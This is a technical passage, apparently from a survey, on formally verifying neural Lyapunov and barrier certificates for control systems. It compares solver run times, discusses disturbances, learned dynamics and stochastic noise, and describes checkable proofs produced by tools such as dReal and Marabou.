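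The ten-variable system in the *LyZNet* paper shows how much the margin can matter. Liu and colleagues checked a quadratic function on all ten variables at once, which took 0.19 seconds on [−1, 1]¹⁰ and 4.3 seconds on [−4, 4]¹⁰ but had not finished after 12 hours on [−10, 10]¹⁰. The solver has to show that 0.2 times the largest of four coordinates stays below a number just under 1. The largest balls that fit in the two smaller boxes have radii 1 and 4, so this quantity is at most 0.2 and 0.8 there. In the largest box, the ball can grow to a radius of almost 5, where the margin vanishes. The solver probably spent those 12 hours on levels with almost no margin.

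A Lyapunov function that certifies nearly the whole region of attraction also has thin margins. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, train a network W to approximate a solution of Zubov's equation,

Ẇ(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive except at the equilibrium. The exact solution is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. Its rate of decrease vanishes at both ends, so at W = 0.99 only 1% of Ψ is left as a margin.

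### Larger networks and harder dynamics

A ReLU network with M units has at most 2^M activation regions, as Ren and colleagues note, because each unit is either on or off. With few state variables, most of these on/off patterns cannot occur. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line. M lines divide the plane into at most 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 regions, which is 211 for 20 units, compared with about a million on/off patterns. With six inputs, the same 20 units can produce up to 60,460 regions. A wider network is therefore much harder to check when the system also has many variables.

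For smooth networks, depth can affect checking time more than the number of units does. Liu and colleagues report that, for a single two-variable oscillator, dReal took about 60 seconds to check a network with two hidden layers of 20 units and about 200 seconds with two layers of 30. With three layers of 10, half as many units as two layers of 30, it took about 2,000 seconds.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network for a fixed linear system with four variables. A larger network can express more barriers, but for this system it only made the proof harder to find. At one setting of the splitting parameters, an affine barrier took 0.6 seconds and succeeded in all ten runs, a network with one hidden layer took 48 seconds and succeeded in nine, and a network with two hidden layers took 146 seconds and succeeded in three. These times include training, which their method combines with verification.

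They describe their method as having polynomial complexity, which is true of one training step for a given number of sets enclosing the zero level. But halving the range of each of the n variables just once produces 2ⁿ sets, and there is no limit on the number of training steps. In their examples with six or more variables, they split only two.

Their largest example has nine variables and sines in four of its equations, yet it took only 1.1 seconds on average. All their barriers for systems with four or more variables are affine, and for this one a suitable barrier can even be found by hand:

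B(x) = −x₁ − 0.775(x₂ + x₄ + x₆ + x₈) − 0.922.

B is at most −0.002 on the initial set and at least 0.003 on the unsafe set. On the whole box, dx₁/dt is at least 0.976, and the other four variables in B change at rates of at most 0.3 in magnitude, so Ḃ is at most −0.976 + 0.775 × 4 × 0.3 = −0.046. The calculation doesn't involve the sines because they affect only x₃, x₅, x₇ and x₉. This example shows that a large number of variables does not by itself make a system hard to verify.

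### Published times

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of bound propagation with dReal. The table lists some of its times alongside those from other groups. All the systems are in continuous time, and ±(6, 8.5) means the box |x₁| ≤ 6, |x₂| ≤ 8.5.

| System | States | Function checked | Region | Verifier and hardware | Time | Source |
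|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, controlled | 2 | neural V and controller | ±(6, 8.5) | α,β-CROWN, GPU | 3.94 s | Li and colleagues |
| Van der Pol, controlled | 2 | neural V and controller | ±(6, 8.5) | dReal, CPU | 39,265 s | Li and colleagues |
| Path tracking, high input limit | 2 | neural V and controller | ±(12, 12) | α,β-CROWN, GPU | 3.77 s | Li and colleagues |
| Path tracking, high input limit | 2 | neural V and controller | ±(12, 12) | dReal, CPU | 114 s | Li and colleagues |
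| Cart and pole | 4 | neural V and controller | ±(4.8, 3.6, 13.2, 13.2) | α,β-CROWN, GPU | 76,443 s | Li and colleagues |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | neural V and controller | only where 0.2 ≤ V ≤ 0.21 | α,β-CROWN, GPU | 104,614 s | Li and colleagues |
| Van der Pol, reversed | 2 | V, two layers of 30 | 95% of region of attraction | dReal, laptop | 973 s | Liu and colleagues |
| Two-machine power grid | 2 | V, two layers of 30 | 82% of region of attraction | dReal, laptop | 3,375 s | Liu and colleagues |
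| Sine benchmark | 9 | affine barrier | ±0.3 in each variable | set-based training, laptop | 1.1 s | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
| Ten coupled oscillators | 20 | ten networks, two layers of 30 | product of ten sublevel sets | dReal in parts, 32-core CPU | 38,521 s | Liu and colleagues |

Li and colleagues summarize their speed-up over dReal as 40 to 10,000 times. The upper figure comes from the Van der Pol system. The lower figure comes from path tracking, where their own times give factors of 30 and 39, depending on the input limit. The other three comparisons give factors of about 120, 410 and 430. All six comparisons use systems with two state variables. dReal never finished on the cart and pole, which has four state variables, so no speed-up can be calculated for it.

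α,β-CROWN took about four seconds to check the networks for the two-variable systems and 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long, for the cart and pole. Training took between 15 and 51 minutes for the two-variable systems and about two hours for the cart and pole, so verification took longer than training only for the cart and pole.

The quadrotor's time covers only the thin-band check of forward invariance described earlier. In another version of the paper, the band is a thousand times thinner, yet the check took 209,504 seconds, twice as long. The runs may differ in other ways, but a thinner band is not necessarily easier to check, because the verifier still has to cover the whole five-dimensional surface V = 0.2 with boxes small enough to decide whether the condition holds.

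The paper also reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, all of which work in discrete time. The factor of 5 fits the path-tracking result, but the gain over the best earlier result is only 2.3 times for the double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) and 2.9 times for Van der Pol. The factor of 150,000 is for the quadrotor, for which no verifier proved convergence. The largest formally verified gain is 330 times, for the cart and pole. Comparing volumes also exaggerates improvements in high dimensions, because a six-dimensional region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has 150,000 times the volume.

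### Why times from different papers are hard to compare

α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU and dReal on a CPU, so their ratio reflects the hardware as well as the algorithms. The test problems also differ more than their names suggest. dReal needed 973 seconds for a Van der Pol system in the *LyZNet* paper and 39,265 seconds for one in Li and colleagues' paper. The second system has a neural controller and a box almost six times as large, and it ran on a different machine.

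The choice of candidate networks also affects how verifiers compare. Certified training favours networks that a particular verifier can check quickly. Another verifier may be slow on those networks, even if it would be fast on networks trained for it. Li and colleagues' comparison used networks from their own training method, and a dReal user might have chosen smaller ones.

Average times can also hide failures. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, tested Fossil 2.0 on 1,000 polynomial systems. They derived each system from a barrier function, so that a barrier was known to exist. They tried ten parameter settings per system and counted a success if any of them worked.

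| State variables | Success rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 73.9% | 4.1 s |
| 4 | 41.7% | 16.8 s |
| 5 | 24.3% | 35.0 s |

The tool failed on three quarters of the five-variable systems, although the mean time for that size looks manageable. The failures may come from the learner as well as the solver. By contrast, Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that Fossil 2.0 solved their nine-variable sine benchmark in all ten runs, averaging 1.6 seconds.

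A fast verification result may also guarantee less than a slower one. Li and colleagues found that Fossil 2.0's region-of-attraction condition doesn't ensure that trajectories stay in the checked domain. In some runs, the tool reported success with a controller that did not stabilize any trajectory.

### Checking a system in parts

Many large systems consist of small parts that influence one another weakly. Liu and colleagues' compositional method applies to systems in which part i, with state xᵢ, follows

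dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where Gᵢⱼ is the influence of part j. Each part has its own function Vᵢ, and together these form a vector Lyapunov function. Choose levels cᵢ < vᵢ for each part. The main condition is that, for some γ > 0,

V̇ᵢ ≤ −γ whenever cᵢ ≤ Vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ vᵢ and Vⱼ(xⱼ) ≤ vⱼ for every other part j.

No trajectory can then leave the set where every Vᵢ is at most vᵢ, provided that each sublevel set lies inside its checked region. For a trajectory to leave, some Vᵢ would have to be the first to exceed its level. At that moment the other parts are still within their levels, so Vᵢ is falling by the condition. Each Vᵢ therefore drops to cᵢ or below in finite time and stays there.

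The solver works on one part or one pair of connected parts at a time, so it never has to handle all the variables together. For each pair, it finds an upper bound gᵢⱼ on the coupling term ∇Vᵢ·Gᵢⱼ. It then checks ∇Vᵢ·fᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ≤ −γ for each part. With ten two-variable parts, no query has more than four variables. If each part has three neighbours and every query uses ten cells per side, the solver needs about 300,000 boxes in total, compared with 10²⁰ for all 20 variables together.

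To prove convergence to the origin, the method uses quadratic functions near it and bounds the effect of each part on the others:

V̇ᵢ ≤ λᵢᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ.

The condition is that some positive levels pᵢ make λᵢᵢpᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼpⱼ negative for every i. In other words, each part's own decay must outweigh everything its neighbours can add. For example, take two copies of the running example, and add μx₂ to the first equation and μx₁ to the second, with μ > 0. For Vᵢ = xᵢ²,

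V̇₁ ≤ −0.5V₁ + 2μx₁x₂ ≤ (μ − 0.5)V₁ + μV₂,

and the same holds with the indices swapped. The test succeeds if μ < 0.25, and this limit is exact, since the origin is unstable for μ > 0.25.

The test can also reject stable systems. If the second coupling term is −μx₁ instead, the two terms cancel in the derivative of V₁ + V₂, and the system converges for every μ. The test still requires μ < 0.25 because it uses only the size of each influence, not its sign.

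In the *LyZNet* paper's ten-variable example, splitting the system into five pairs of variables reduced the time for the check on [−10, 10]¹⁰ from over 12 hours to about two seconds. That example used quadratic functions. Liu and colleagues' compositional paper used neural functions for a network of ten reversed Van der Pol oscillators, which has 20 state variables and coupling strengths between −0.1 and 0.1.

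They started from the sublevel sets that dReal had certified for each oscillator alone, then lowered all ten levels by the same factor until the coupled check passed. With the sparser of two connection patterns, the best networks, which had two layers of 30 units, passed at 33% of the original levels. With the denser pattern, they passed at 23%, and networks with two layers of 20 units failed completely. The successful checks took between 5 and 13 hours.

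The certified set is smaller than these percentages suggest. If the area of each sublevel set is proportional to its level, as it is for a quadratic function, multiplying the level by 0.33 in all ten parts leaves 0.33¹⁰ of the volume, or about 0.0015%. Some of the lost states may no longer converge once the oscillators are coupled.

The largest system among the neural certificates compared here has 20 state variables, and that result depends on weak coupling. Dai and colleagues used a mixed-integer method to check a 12-variable quadrotor as a whole, but only for fitted dynamics. Using the system's own equations, SEEV verified a ReLU barrier with eight state variables, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues verified an affine one with nine. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a 12-variable quadrotor, and more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. However, a longer gradient search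 often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

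## What is guaranteed when the dynamics are uncertain or disturbed?

A certificate is a proof about the equations that the user gave to the solver. The real system may differ from those equations, for example because wind pushes a drone or nobody knows the exact friction in a joint. A proof can cover such differences if the user supplies a bound on them, but it then often guarantees only that the state gets near the equilibrium, not that it converges to it.

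### Disturbances as extra variables

Suppose dx/dt = f(x, d), where the disturbance d may change over time but stays in a known set W. The decrease condition becomes

for every x in D other than 0 and every d in W, ∇V(x)·f(x, d) < 0.

A counterexample is a state x and a disturbance d that together violate the inequality, so the solver treats d as another variable. This is easier than checking that a suitable control input exists, but each component of d adds a dimension to the search. If each dimension is split into ten intervals, three disturbance components multiply the number of boxes by a thousand.

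A formula for the worst case avoids the extra variables when the disturbance is simply added. For dx/dt = f(x) + Gd with ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x), the largest possible Lie derivative is

∇V(x)·f(x) + ε(x)‖Gᵀ∇V(x)‖.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses this expression for both training and verification. The expression is exact, because a disturbance of length ε(x) along Gᵀ∇V(x) attains the maximum. If each component of d is bounded separately, the second term becomes a sum of absolute values.

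When d enters f nonlinearly, there is usually no such formula. In discrete time, V(g(x) + w) depends nonlinearly on w even though w is only added to g(x), so the extra variables usually remain.

### Unknown parameters

An unknown parameter is a fixed number, such as a mass, that is known only to lie within a given range. Each condition that Cao and colleagues check must hold for every combination of parameter and state values. They note that most existing benchmark systems have no parameters.

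In the running example, replace the coefficient 0.25 by an unknown θ between 0 and 0.4. With V = x²,

V̇(x) = −x² + 2θx tanh(x) ≤ −0.2x².

The worst case is θ = 0.4, because x tanh(x) is never negative. The same Lyapunov function therefore proves convergence for every θ in the range, even if θ varies over time. Convergence is still possible despite the uncertainty because the origin is an equilibrium for every θ.

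The system dx/dt = θ − x has its equilibrium at x = θ, so no single function of x is a Lyapunov function for every θ. The function V(x, θ) = (x − θ)² works only if θ is constant, in which case its derivative is −2(x − θ)². A sublevel set of V also depends on θ, so a user who doesn't know θ can rely only on states that lie in the set for every possible θ.

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses barrier functions that depend on a parameter in this way. It warns that a barrier that withstands disturbances at the true parameter value may fail at other values in the range.

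### The running example with a disturbance

Now add a disturbance to the running example:

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.05.

With V = x², the Lie derivative gains the term 2xd, which is at most 0.1|x|, so

V̇ ≤ −0.5x² + 0.1|x|.

The right side is negative only for |x| > 0.2. On 0.25 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, V̇ never exceeds about −0.007, so a delta-complete solver with δ below that magnitude must return unsat. If the state starts at x = 1, the same calculation shows that |x| stays at or below 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.25t), so the state comes within 0.25 of the origin in at most about 11 time units.

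If d stays at 0.05, the state settles at about 0.197, so no Lyapunov function could prove convergence to zero, and the bound of 0.2 is nearly exact.

The guarantee is uniform ultimate boundedness, which means that the trajectory stays within a fixed distance of the origin after a time that depends only on how far away it started. As with epsilon-stability, the fixed distance can exceed the radius of the ball that the check leaves out.

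Trajectories can still converge if the disturbance shrinks with the state. If |d| ≤ 0.1|x|, the disturbance adds at most 0.2x² to V̇, so V̇ ≤ −0.3x² and every trajectory converges to the origin.

### Bounded disturbances in discrete time

For x_{t+1} = g(x_t, w_t), Li and colleagues measure the size of the disturbance by a function ψ(w) and assume ψ(w_t) ≤ v at every step. Let S be the set of states in the box D with V(x) ≤ ρ, where V is continuous, zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Suppose that, for some κ between 0 and 1, every x in S and every permitted w satisfy

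- V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w);
- g(x, w) is in D.

If v/κ ≤ ρ, no trajectory that starts in S ever leaves it.

If x is in S, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is at most ρ because v ≤ κρ. The next state is also in D, so it is in S, and by induction so is every later state.

V also eventually falls to v/κ or arbitrarily close to it, by the same argument that gave the bound e/κ for numerical tolerances.

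A verifier that accepts only boxes can check, for every x in D and every w in a box of disturbances,

(both conditions hold) or V(x) > ρ or ψ(w) > v.

The discrete running example is x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.25 tanh(x_t) + w_t with |w_t| ≤ 0.05. With V = |x| and ψ(w) = |w|, the next value of V is at most 0.75|x| + |w|, so κ = 0.25, v = 0.05 and v/κ = 0.2. Every interval [−ρ, ρ] with ρ ≥ 0.2 is therefore invariant.

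### Robust barrier functions

Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, defines barriers for a perturbed vector field, dx/dt = f(x) + d, where d can be any signal of length at most r. With the signs used here, a robust barrier function has B ≤ 0 at the initial states, B > 0 at the unsafe states, and

∇B(x)·(f(x) + d) < 0 whenever B(x) = 0 and ‖d‖ ≤ r.

The proof for ordinary barrier functions still works, and the worst case again has a closed form:

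∇B(x)·f(x) + r‖∇B(x)‖ < 0.

For the barrier B(x) = x² − 2.25 in the running example, the Lie derivative at x = ±1.5 is about −1.57 and the gradient has length 3. The barrier condition therefore still holds under any disturbance smaller than about 0.52, which is ten times the disturbance that already prevents convergence.

In discrete time, the condition is B(g(x) + d) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every permitted d.

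A system can be safe under a disturbance and still have no robust barrier function. Liu considers dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.2 and initial states in [−0.1, 0.1]. If the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 0.2, the system is safe, because trajectories get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reach it. However, a barrier function B would have to cross from zero to positive somewhere below 0.2, where d = 0.2 still pushes the state toward 0.2.

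The difficulty does not arise if there is a gap between the unsafe set and the states that trajectories can approach. Liu proves that, under mild technical conditions, a robust barrier then exists for every disturbance bound smaller than r, and constructs the barrier from a Lyapunov function.

### The solver's delta is not a model error

dReal's δ relaxes the inequalities in a formula. It does not perturb the physical system. With V = 100x², the box-splitting loop returns unsat on [0.1, 1] even for δ = 1, since this is equivalent to using x² with δ = 0.01. But a constant disturbance of only 0.03 makes V rise at x = 0.1.

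To get robustness, the user has to ask for a margin. Suppose the solver proves V̇(x) < −β on a region for the model f, and that ‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ M there. If the true vector field F differs from f by at most β/M, then

∇V·F = ∇V·f + ∇V·(F − f) < −β + M(β/M) = 0,

so V also decreases for the true system. Scaling V changes β and M by the same factor, so the tolerated error β/M, unlike δ, doesn't depend on the scale of V.

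On [0.5, 1] in the running example, V̇ is at most about −0.134 and the gradient is at most 2, which gives a tolerated error of about 0.067. This is half the true limit of about 0.134, because the calculation combines the smallest margin, at x = 0.5, with the largest gradient, at x = 1. Checking ∇V·f + r‖∇V‖ < 0 at each state gives the full limit.

The tolerance in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, also called δ, does weaken the proof, because the verifier can report success when the condition V̇ ≤ −ω(x) holds only to within δ. V is therefore guaranteed to decrease only where the required rate ω(x) exceeds δ.

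### Learned dynamics

If the equations are unknown, one can learn a model from measurements and treat its error as a disturbance. The guarantee is then only as strong as the bound on that error.

Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, derive such a bound. They train a network φ(x, u) on measured velocities f(x, u) and record its largest error on the samples, α. Let s be a distance such that every pair of state and input has a sample within s, and let K_f and K_φ be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the network. Going from an arbitrary pair to the nearest sample changes f by at most K_f s. At the sample, the two functions differ by at most α, and going back changes φ by at most K_φ s. So everywhere

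‖f(x, u) − φ(x, u)‖ ≤ K_f s + α + K_φ s.

If the error bound is less than β/M, it is enough for dReal to prove V̇ < −β for the learned model. For the two-variable Van der Pol system, K_f = 3.46, K_φ = 5.20, s = 0.0005, α = 0.0085, M = 1.249 and β = 0.02. These values give an error bound of 0.0128, which is less than β/M = 0.0160.

This took nine million samples, which *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) describes as a grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points over a square of side 3. The centre of a grid cell is then about 0.0007 from the nearest sample, slightly more than the stated 0.0005. The corrected error bound, 0.0146, is still small enough.

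The same grid in six variables would need 7 × 10²⁰ points. An input also adds a dimension. In the path-following experiment, Zhou and colleagues use s = 0.0001, with two state variables and an input between −5 and 5. Covering all states and inputs this densely would take more than two trillion samples, so a practical data set would have to be limited to inputs close to those the controller produces.

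Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known, although f is not. Estimating K_f from the steepest slope between samples can give a value that is too low, but never one that is too high. The bound also assumes that the measured velocities are exact, so any measurement error has to be added to α.

The margin β is unattainable near the origin, so the query excludes a ball around it. The argument for asymptotic stability then assumes that the linear part of the dynamics is known and that a linear controller's region of attraction contains the ball. But the linear part alone doesn't determine how large that region is.

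### Using fewer samples

Hsieh and colleagues skip the model and bound the Lie derivative directly. If a sample at x̄ has velocity ȳ, and L is a Lipschitz constant of f, then at any other state x

V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + L‖x − x̄‖‖∇V(x)‖.

The method divides the region into triangles, or simplices in higher dimensions, with samples at the corners. dReal checks that at every state in a triangle, at least one corner gives a negative upper bound on V's rate of change. If dReal finds a state where no corner does, the method measures the velocity there. If V does not decrease at that state, this disproves the candidate. Otherwise, the state becomes a new sample that divides the region more finely.

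The running example shows why this saves samples. The vector field has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so for V = x² a sample at x̄ > 0 proves that V decreases between 0.5 tanh(x̄) and 2x̄ − 0.5 tanh(x̄). Near the origin, this interval is roughly 0.5x̄ to 1.5x̄. Seven well-placed samples cover [0.001, 1], while evenly spaced samples must be as close together everywhere as they are near 0.001, which takes 500.

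For Van der Pol, their method needed 488 samples and 1.63 seconds. The comparison with nine million is not entirely fair, because it uses a quadratic V and doesn't learn a model of the dynamics. The number of samples also grows quickly with the size of the region. For one two-variable system, it rose from 96 at radius 1 to 116,843 at radius 5, and the run at radius 10 stopped at the limit of 500,000 samples.

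A steep controller causes a similar problem. For an inverted pendulum with a neural controller from the 2022 paper, the Lipschitz constants were around 10,000. The method took 78,182 samples and stopped without a proof, although a separate dReal check using the true equations confirmed the candidate.

Like the 2022 method, this one assumes a known Lipschitz constant and the ability to measure the system at any chosen state, which may be impractical or impossible. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) instead derives a discrete-time model from a single trajectory, provided the data are varied enough, and checks a neural barrier with an SMT solver. This approach must also assume some restriction on the form of the dynamics, because a finite trajectory cannot otherwise determine them at states it did not visit.

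*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With a stated confidence, it bounds the probability of failure on new data drawn in the same way as the samples, but it doesn't cover every state.

### Random noise

Some disturbances are unbounded. In the discrete running example, suppose w_t is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and is drawn independently at each step. From any state, the chance of landing at |x| ≥ 2 on the next step is at least 6 in 100,000. The chance that |x| stays below 2 for 100,000 steps is therefore at most about 0.2%, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

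For linear systems, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a worst-case guarantee for all time when disturbances are bounded. Unbounded disturbances allow only a probabilistic guarantee over a finite time.

Noise that vanishes at the equilibrium is less harmful. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* studies dX = f(X)dt + σ(X)dB, where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent Gaussian steps. The expected rate of change of V is

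LV = ∇V·f + ½ tr(σᵀ(∇²V)σ),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term appears because random steps in both directions raise the average of a function that curves upwards.

If V is positive and LV negative at every nonzero state where V < c, then a trajectory from x₀ stays in this set and converges to the origin with probability at least

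1 − V(x₀)/c.

This holds because the expected value of V cannot rise before the trajectory leaves the set. A trajectory that leaves has V = c at that moment, so c times the probability of leaving is at most V(x₀).

In the running example, let σ(x) = 0.5x. With V = x², LV ≤ −0.25x², so the probability of converging from x = 1 without reaching |x| = 2 is at least 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The function V = |x|³ also satisfies the condition and raises this lower bound to 87.5%, so the bound depends on the choice of V.

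The paper combines a quadratic V near the origin with a neural function W farther out. If W brings the state to V ≤ c₁ and V is valid up to c₂, the probability of convergence is at least

(1 − c₁/c₂)(1 − W(x₀)/β₂),

where β₂ is the outer level of W. dReal checked the conditions for a noisy Van der Pol system, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units. The certified region was larger than those from a quadratic function and from sum-of-squares optimization. In simulations from a point outside the noise-free region of attraction, more than 10% of 10,000 trajectories also converged, so noise can sometimes help.

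Barrier functions can bound the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state within a finite time, but a system may meet its safety requirement and still have no barrier function of the prescribed form. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives conditions under which one must exist.

The solver doesn't check the noise model. The stochastic convergence result assumes that f and σ are known and that σ(0) = 0. If σ were 0.1 everywhere in the running example, LV would be 0.01 at the origin, so noise would keep pushing the state away from it. Wind gusts lasting several seconds don't have the independent increments of Brownian motion, so the computed probability wouldn't apply to them.

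## Can someone else re-check the result without trusting the solver?

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by evaluating the formula at the state the solver returned. An unsat answer covers infinitely many states, so no one can check it by evaluating the formula at each one. Some solvers therefore write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

A full guarantee needs two proofs. The first shows that the Lyapunov or barrier conditions imply stability or safety, and because it is a general theorem, it only has to be proved once. The second shows that a particular function satisfies those conditions, and it has to be redone for every new network. Machine-checked examples of each proof exist, but none of the projects described below combines them for a trained neural certificate.

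### What the user has to trust

A user who accepts an unsat result without a proof relies on the solver's code, its handling of rounding, the libraries that compute functions such as sine, and the program that translated the network into a formula.

While building dReal, Gao and colleagues found that the C library in Ubuntu 12.10 returned a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592 when rounding upwards. The true value is about −0.65. A number that large is harmless as the upper end of an interval, although it gives no useful bound. If it were used as the lower end, the interval would exclude the true value, and the solver could discard a box that contains a counterexample.

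Careful interval arithmetic rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to the nearest representable number and gives no such guarantee. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 1 + x² rounds to 1 whenever |x| is below about 0.00024. If a network computes V(x) = x² as φ(x) − φ(0), with φ(x) = 1 + x², it returns zero at all these states, although the exact V is positive everywhere except the origin.

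Rounding also affected the 2025 edition of an annual contest for neural-network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once with exact replays and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. In the main track, the tolerance raised the number of wrong or unsupported answers from 62 to 495, and all 433 additional ones were unsat answers. Some of these may be correct over the real numbers, because a counterexample accepted within the tolerance may not actually violate the property, but the answers alone don't show which.

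α,β-CROWN, which won the contest, had no errors under either rule. This is good evidence but not proof, since the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They count unsat as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Translation errors are harder to notice, because the solver may correctly solve the wrong formula. One example is the mixed-integer formula with swapped bounds, which no candidate could fail. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes others that arise when a program exports a trained network to a verifier's format. Some export tools record only the operations the network performs on one sample input, so they can miss a branch that this input does not trigger.

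A correct proof over the real numbers doesn't automatically cover the program that runs on the device. If the controller is fixed, the device never computes V, so only the controller's rounding matters, and one can treat it as a disturbance. In the running example, if the error in the controller's output is at most 10⁻⁷, the state still gets to within about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the origin.

### Proofs from dReal

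Gao and colleagues (2014) turn a dReal run that ended in unsat into a proof tree. The root is the claim that the constraint fails everywhere in the starting box. Each split or pruning step divides a claim about one box into claims about smaller boxes. At the leaves, the boxes are small enough for a simple calculation to show that the constraint fails.

The running example on [0.5, 1] needs one split. The constraint is V̇(x) ≥ 0, and the proof consists of three facts:

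- on [0.5, 0.75], V̇(x) ≤ −0.25 + 0.375 tanh(0.75) < 0;
- on [0.75, 1], V̇(x) ≤ −0.5625 + 0.5 tanh(1) < 0;
- the two intervals together cover [0.5, 1].

The first fact requires tanh(0.75) < 2/3, which is equivalent to e^1.5 < 5. The second requires only that tanh never exceeds 1. A reader can confirm both without knowing how the solver chose the split.

The proof system combines such facts with two rules. If the constraint fails on each of two boxes, it fails on their union, and if it fails on a set, it fails on every box inside it. The checker applies these rules, compares the endpoints of intervals and evaluates the leaves with its own reliable interval arithmetic. An error in the solver's numerical code therefore cannot make a false claim pass unless the checker has a matching error.

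The checker uses simpler arithmetic than the solver, so the checker may fail to confirm a correct step. Suppose the solver uses an advanced pruning rule to discard [0.6, 1] in one step. The checker's upper bound on V̇ there is −0.36 + 0.381 = 0.021, which is positive, so it can't confirm the step. It then splits the box and sends both halves back to the solver, with a smaller δ, for more detailed proofs. In this example, neither half needs more detail, because the upper bounds are negative: −0.094 on [0.6, 0.8] and −0.259 on [0.8, 1].

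The test problems came from Flyspeck, a project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal balls. The proof depends on hundreds of inequalities with square roots and inverse trigonometric functions. dReal ran on 916 of them, with δ = 0.001 and a five-minute limit for each. It returned unsat for 107, and the checker validated proofs for 72 of these.

Checking took 17 to 300 times as long as solving in the 23 validated cases that Gao and colleagues list. In the longest of these, dReal solved the problem in 1.7 seconds and wrote a proof of more than two million lines, which the checker validated in 204 seconds. Another proof had over six million lines, and the checker did not finish it within 300 seconds. A short proof can also be hard to check. dReal solved one problem in 0.01 seconds with an 11-line proof, but the checker generated 8,191 subproblems without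 finishing.

The checker had no formal proof of correctness, and implementing it in a standard proof assistant was left to future work. dReal could generate proofs in 2014, but anyone who needs this feature would need to confirm that their version still has it. Papers on neural certificates generally report only dReal's answer.

### Proofs from neural-network verifiers

For ReLU networks, the leaves of the proof tree can be purely linear. Marabou, a neural-network verifier, splits on whether a unit is on or off and uses linear programming in each branch. When a branch contains no counterexample, Farkas' lemma guarantees that there are multipliers that combine the branch's constraints into a contradiction.

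Take x′ = 0.5x with V(x) = |x|, and require V to fall by at least 10% per step outside |x| < 0.1. In the branch where x is positive, a violation would satisfy

0.5x − 0.9x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0.1.

Adding 0.4 times the second inequality to the first gives 0 ≥ 0.04, which is false. The proof of this leaf consists of the two multipliers, 1 and 0.4. The solver can find them in floating point because the checker recomputes the sum with exact fractions. Rounding errors in the multipliers don't matter as long as the exact sum is still a contradiction.

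These proofs become large because Marabou also records every bound it derives, such as "this unit's input is at most 5", and each such lemma needs its own proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which lemmas the leaves use and delete the rest. They then look for leaves where the contradiction holds with a margin. If a sum is −2 and only needs to be negative, the proof can use a looser bound that doesn't depend on the lemma.

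Across six benchmarks, the best minimization method made proofs 37–82% smaller and checking 30–88% faster, while adding 7–20% to the verification time. One of these benchmarks, CERSYVE, consists of neural safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network contains the dynamics and the controller. The average CERSYVE proof shrank from about 164,000 lemmas and leaves to 51,000, and the time to check it fell from 13.8 to 2.8 seconds. Although the networks had at most 198 ReLU units, one of the six unsat queries ran out of memory with every method.

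Marabou's own format limits who can check these proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) therefore combine Marabou with a SAT solver in *Picid* and write the proofs in Alethe, a format that several independent checkers can read. They used Carcara, which computes with arbitrary precision but has not itself been formally proved correct.

On 20 CERSYVE queries, the single-core version of Picid returned unsat nine times. Carcara accepted six complete proofs and rejected one. The other two had holes, which are steps that Picid marked as unproved because its own sanity check had failed. With 16 cores, Picid returned unsat ten times and produced seven complete proofs, one proof with a hole and two invalid proofs.

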